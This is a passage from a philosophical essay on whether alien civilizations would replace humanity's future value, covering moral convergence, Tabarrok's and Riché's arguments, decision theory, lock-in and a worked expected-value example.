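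Even then, their restraint might not be a moral sacrifice. Aliens might stay hidden for fear that a stronger species would destroy them, or prefer virtual worlds that need little space. Selection and self-interest could explain both. Mulgan can answer that such motives are unlikely to be universal. This is reasonable, but his explanation allows no exceptions either, since every lasting civilization would have to discover the same values and every group within it would have to obey them. The sky would look just as quiet if a few species were unable to expand and the rest preferred not to.

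We would have better evidence of moral discovery if we knew that aliens could have expanded safely, badly wanted to, and stopped after concluding that it was wrong. If many species with separate histories had done this, Mulgan's explanation would be much more persuasive, even though humans might find their conclusion strange. Bostrom asks why, if there are independent moral truths, our species should be better at finding them than species that know far more about everything else. A realist who learned of such widespread agreement would have good reason to suspect that humans were mistaken.

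## What convergence would change about the value of an alien future

If many alien species reasoned their way to the same moral truths, human extinction might make little difference to what happened in the galaxy afterwards. Several writers have tried to work out how much difference it would make, mainly to decide whether preventing extinction matters more than improving the future humanity will have if it survives.

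### Parfit, Singer and aliens

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought killing the last 1 per cent would make a greater difference than killing the first 99, because it would also prevent all the generations who might have descended from the survivors.

In *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, Tabarrok (2022) combines this concern for the distant future with Peter Singer's view that beings of any species can matter morally. He imagines an astronomer who notices artificial light on the dark side of a planet orbiting Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the Sun. Finding aliens so close would suggest that the galaxy contains billions of civilizations. If humanity died out, one of them would settle the space we left, and if humanity expanded, it would mostly take space from them. Tabarrok concludes that an impartial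 person would have no reason to favour a human future, and that killing the first 99 per cent of humanity would then be worse than killing the last 1 per cent.

He also thinks we should take bigger gambles if aliens could replace us. AI and biotechnology might destroy humanity or greatly improve its future, and the risk is easier to accept if human extinction would not leave the galaxy empty. Readers of the post objected that an AI system that destroyed humanity might then destroy the aliens.

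Tabarrok's conclusion about the last 1 per cent holds only if aliens would replace us almost completely. If they left even a tenth of our share of the galaxy unused, that tenth could support far more people than are alive today. Aliens would also have to use the rest about as well as we would. Tabarrok accepts that humans might create more value than aliens with the same energy, but thinks we would have too little data to expect humans to be anything other than average.

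A commenter on Tabarrok's post argued that even a 20 per cent chance that utilitarianism is peculiar to humans would be enough for a utilitarian to favour a human future, all else being equal. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that both species would become utilitarians and each create a future worth 1, and a 20 per cent chance that only humans would, while the aliens created nothing of value. The human future would have an expected value of 1 and the alien future 0.8, so the commenter is right about which to prefer. But with aliens to succeed us, human extinction would still be far less bad than in an empty universe, because it would lose a fifth of the expected value instead of all of it. The preference could also reverse if aliens were more likely than humans to discover the moral truth.

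### How much of our share aliens would claim

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), Maxime Riché proposes that other civilizations would eventually claim most of the resources that humanity could have claimed, and that they would produce about as much value per unit of resources as humanity would. If both hypotheses are true, whether humanity ever settles space matters much less than how well it behaves if it does.

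Riché's best estimate is that, without us, other civilizations would claim 84 per cent of our potential resources. He based this on a 2022 model by Tristan Cook, who simulated civilizations that appear at different times and then expand as fast as they can. Riché measured areas on one of Cook's graphs and found that, on average, about 16 per cent of humanity's share would go unclaimed. A more conservative 2019 model by Lukas Finnveden puts the unclaimed part at 36 per cent, so others would claim 64 per cent.

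Both figures rely on evidential decision theory, under which you should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of you on distant copies of Earth, your choice is evidence that they choose the same way, so under this theory you should count the effects of their choices too. Under causal decision theory, you should count only what your own action causes.

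The choice of decision theory can change how much of our share we expect others to claim if we die out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two universes are equally likely to be ours. The empty one has a single Earth, whose descendants could claim 10 units of resources that nobody else would ever claim. The crowded one has 20 copies of Earth, each of which could claim only 2 units, and others would take 90 per cent of any copy's share if it died out. A causal decision theorist gives the universes weights of 10 and 2, and so expects others to claim 0.9 × 2/12, or 15 per cent. An evidential decision theorist counts all 20 copies, which makes the weights 10 and 40, and so expects others to claim 0.9 × 40/50, or 72 per cent.

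Riché therefore thinks his first hypothesis is mostly wrong under causal decision theory. He puts the claimed share below 50 per cent on Cook's model and below 1 per cent on Finnveden's, so not everyone need accept the 84 per cent as a forecast about our part of the universe. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Riché quotes, thinks we are more likely to be alone in the region we could affect.

Many stars would burn out before a later civilization arrived, and Riché's rough allowance for this lowers the figure from 84 per cent to about 79. But Earth may stay habitable for another one or two billion years, which could be long enough for another intelligent species to evolve here and claim our share.

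### Whether aliens would use it equally well

For his second hypothesis, Riché starts from the principle of mediocrity, that we should assume we are typical unless we have evidence that we aren't. In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, he argues that we know very little about how a species' character affects what its descendants do millions of years later, so we would have to find that humanity was strongly abnormal before expecting its future to be much better or worse than those of other species. He also thinks the contests a species must win to reach space would make the winners more alike.

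The evidence on whether humans are unusual is mixed. Riché quotes Brian Tomasik, who thinks humans are exceptionally compassionate and that a species more like chimpanzees would probably be worse. He also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who weighs our growing concern for outsiders against genocide, factory farming and our readiness to plan attacks. Tomasik adds that minds created by humans might suffer more, by our standards, than minds created by aliens, because human-created minds would be more like ours.

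Not knowing how two futures differ justifies giving them the same expected value only if we have no more reason to favor one than the other. If our standard is what we would value after reflection, we have a reason to favor the human future, because our descendants' values start closer to ours than aliens' values do, but if the standard is an independent moral truth, being human is no obvious advantage. The principle of mediocrity therefore looks more plausible to someone who already accepts moral realism.

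The philanthropic adviser Tyler John raised a different objection in Tremlett's (2025) *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online debate. He said he could steer humanity towards the futures he thought best, but had no influence over aliens. Riché answered that his hypothesis is about how much value we should expect each civilization to produce, regardless of who can influence it. This seems mostly right, since alien civilizations presumably have their own reformers. John's influence makes a human future better than an alien one only if those reformers are less effective or have worse aims. Whether their aims would be worse depends largely on whether values converge.

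John also asked whether the same reasoning would make it acceptable to release an AI system with the wrong goals. Riché replied that an alien civilization has some chance of building AI with good values, whereas a system with the wrong goals has already failed to acquire them.

MacAskill objected that the principle gives no definite value to an alien future. Suppose the human future is worth V, but we could raise or lower its value if we all worked on it. We could assume that an average alien future is worth V, the higher figure or the lower one, but any choice would be arbitrary. He would instead compare our prospects with those of a civilization chosen at random. Riché replied that the problem is small if our efforts change the value by less than 1 per cent. That reply is hard to reconcile with his advice to concentrate on improving the human future, since doing so would then achieve little.

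Tremlett's participants also discussed person-affecting views, on which it is good to make people happy but not to create happy people. What we do now changes which humans will be born, so it is hard to benefit any particular person in the distant future. MacAskill pointed out that our actions don't change which distant aliens will exist. Leaving them our resources could therefore benefit particular individuals, so someone who accepts a person-affecting view could even prefer an alien future.

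### Widespread, accurate and motivational convergence

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity itself would converge on the right values. Under what they call widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, most people with power come to understand what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it. They must want to promote the good *de dicto*, that is, whatever the good turns out to be. If this kind of convergence were likely enough, even a world dictator might create an excellent future, because he would discover what was good and come to want it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay held this view.

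Moorhouse and MacAskill think such convergence is unlikely, partly because people might avoid truths that would require sacrifices. But the future could still be good even if most people don't converge. If a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, found the correct view and wanted to act on it, they could bargain with everyone else. For example, if most people wanted a comfortable society in the Milky Way and cared little about other galaxies, while a few total utilitarians wanted to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy beings, each group could get nearly everything it wanted.

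Bargaining also allows threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless those who do care hand over resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if people used 1 per cent of all resources to carry out the worst threats, and bad things weighed 100 times as much as good ones, the future would be worse than nothing.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade led him to raise this to about 10 per cent, and after further analysis he lowered it to between 5 and 10. The estimate is an average over good and bad outcomes, including those that involve trade, so it is not the probability of convergence. It is also his personal judgement rather than the output of a model.

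### What can block convergence

Even if most people would converge in good conditions, those conditions may never arise. Extinction could prevent them, and so could competition. Suppose every household in the imagined species came to believe it should save members who can no longer have children. Households that acted on this belief might grow more slowly than those that ignored it. After a thousand years, most of the population could belong to households that still put the lineage first, even though nobody had found a flaw in the argument against doing so.

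Competition can also favour better values. As the Forethought essay points out, people who care about future generations may save more and have more children, and so gradually come to control more of the world. But patient people can have bad values too, and a civilization might make its most important decisions before this process is complete.

Anyone who considers certain false beliefs might be likely to accept them, and those beliefs might also discourage further questions. Such beliefs could be about ordinary facts. A society with excellent values could still do great harm if it wrongly believed that its digital workers felt nothing.

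Lock-in means that a particular distribution of power, set of values or form of government becomes effectively permanent. AI systems could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely, or keep alive rulers who would enforce them, and whoever settled a star system first might be able to defend it for ever. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) warns that lock-in could happen within our lifetimes. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill judged lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction, while the philosopher Andreas Mogensen thought extinction at least as likely. If lock-in comes before people have reflected much on their values, it makes no difference what they would eventually have discovered.

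These obstacles threaten alien civilizations as well as ours. Even if two species could discover the same moral truths, only one of them might keep its options open long enough to find them.

### A worked example

We can combine these considerations to estimate how much expected value would be lost if humanity were absent. All the inputs below are illustrative, except that aliens' share of our resources is Riché's estimate. The five steps from moral truth to a shared future get these probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

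1. Moral truths exist: 0.6.
2. Species can know them: 0.7.
3. Different species think about the same ones: 0.8.
4. Knowing them motivates: 0.6.
5. That motive governs the whole civilization: 0.5.

The probability that all five hold is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1008, or about 10 per cent.

Let a converged future be worth 1 if it uses everything that humanity could have claimed. Without convergence, let a human-descended future be worth 0.1 and an alien one 0.02, since our descendants would start with values closer to ours. Aliens claim 84 per cent of the resources. The expected values are then

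Human future: (0.1008 × 1) + (0.8992 × 0.1) = 0.191

Alien future: 0.84 × [(0.1008 × 1) + (0.8992 × 0.02)] = 0.100

Without humanity, the expected value falls from 0.191 to 0.100, a loss of about 48 per cent.

Now suppose that moral knowledge is much less likely to motivate, and lower the fourth probability from 0.6 to 0.1. The chance of convergence falls to 0.0168:

Human future: (0.0168 × 1) + (0.9832 × 0.1) = 0.115

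Alien future: 0.84 × [(0.0168 × 1) + (0.9832 × 0.02)] = 0.031

The loss is now about 73 per cent. An argument about whether moral judgements motivate can therefore greatly affect how replaceable humanity is.

Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps hold, or we would count some doubts twice. No species can know moral truths that don't exist, so someone who gives their existence a probability of 0.6 must give at most 0.6 to the claim that species know them. In the example, the probability that they exist and species can know them is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. Multiplying 0.42 by 0.6 again would count the doubt about their existence twice. The way one step holds can also affect the probability of the next. If moral truths are natural facts about how a species flourishes, they may be fairly easy to discover, but different species are then less likely to be thinking about the same ones.

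The same probabilities apply to both civilizations because the metaethical facts are the same everywhere. If there are no moral truths on Earth, there are none on other planets either, and if internalism is true, it is true of every possible mind. The second calculation therefore lowers the chance of motivation for humans as well as aliens. If we lowered it only for aliens, the loss would rise to about 84 per cent, which matches Riché's figure only by coincidence. But to do that, we would need some reason to think that moral knowledge motivates humans more than aliens.

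The fifth step is different because competition or lock-in could stop one civilization but not the other. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of passing it, the expected values would stay the same. But the probability that aliens would converge on the moral truth while humans failed to would be 0.2016 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 5 per cent. In that case, replacing humanity with aliens would greatly improve the future.

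### Why the converged futures count for so much

Convergence has only a 10 per cent chance in the first calculation, but it provides 53 per cent of the expected value of the human future and 85 per cent of the expected value of the alien one. If values converge, human absence loses only the 16 per cent of resources that nobody claims. If they don't, it loses 83 per cent of the value, because aliens would produce 0.84 × 0.02 instead of 0.1. Weighting each case by both its probability and the value at stake gives an expected loss of 48 per cent. Averaging the two percentages by probability alone would give 76 per cent, which is too high because 16 per cent of a future worth 1 is more than 83 per cent of a future worth 0.1.

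Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that where to direct effort depends on how widely values would converge. They doubt that humans would converge without aliens and AI systems doing so too, because shared human preferences are too vague to settle exactly what the best future contains. They think it more likely that something about the world draws many kinds of mind to the same values, or that even humans end up far apart. If humans end up far apart, a person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold might add only a millionth of the future's potential value. If many kinds of mind converge, the future has a much higher expected value, and slightly improving everyone's prospects could achieve more.

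This is a good reason to give extra weight to cases in which minds converge, but it doesn't make preventing extinction especially important in those cases. Convergence raises the value of the human future but reduces the share of that value that depends on humans. If aliens would come to share our values and claim most of our resources, they would also be the best replacements we could have.

The table shows how the result changes with other inputs. Each row changes only what it mentions.

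| Inputs | Human future | Alien future | Loss without humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first calculation | 0.191 | 0.100 | 48% |
| Moral knowledge motivates with probability 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.031 | 73% |
| No chance of convergence | 0.100 | 0.017 | 83% |
| Aliens claim 64% of the resources | 0.191 | 0.076 | 60% |
| Aliens claim 50% of the resources | 0.191 | 0.059 | 69% |
| Unconverged alien futures are also worth 0.1 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 16% |
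| Unconverged alien futures are worth 0.1 if there are moral truths and 0.02 if there are none | 0.191 | 0.133 | 30% |

Riché's second hypothesis corresponds to the row with a 16 per cent loss. The last row may be the most reasonable for a realist. If there are moral truths but neither species discovers or follows them, it is unclear why the human future should come closer to them than the alien one. If there are no moral truths, we have to judge both futures by our own values, and can expect our descendants to do better by those values than aliens would. The original assumption that unconverged human futures are five times as good as alien ones therefore needs more support if there are moral truths than if there are none.

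The example also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. If an unconverged human future were worth −0.1 because it contained so much suffering, the human future would have an expected value of only 0.011. The alien future, still worth 0.100, would be about nine times as good.

Another assumption is that twice the resources produce twice the value. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill described a happy, peaceful society that never leaves the solar system and lasts for five billion years. About 10<sup>22</sup> stars may be within reach, but he finds it hard to believe that this society would achieve less than one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of all possible value. If value levels off as a civilization grows, the 16 per cent of our resources that aliens left unclaimed would hardly matter, and it would matter more whether anyone created a good society at all.

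With the original inputs, improving humanity's chance of acting well looks more valuable than improving its chance of surviving. Nobody can change whether there are moral truths, but people might be able to prevent an early lock-in. Raising the fifth probability from 0.5 to 0.55 for humanity alone would add about 0.009 to the expected value of a human future. Since replacing humans with aliens lowers expected value by 0.091, we would have to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points to match that gain. However, cutting that risk might be easier, and it would also save people alive now, which the calculation leaves out.
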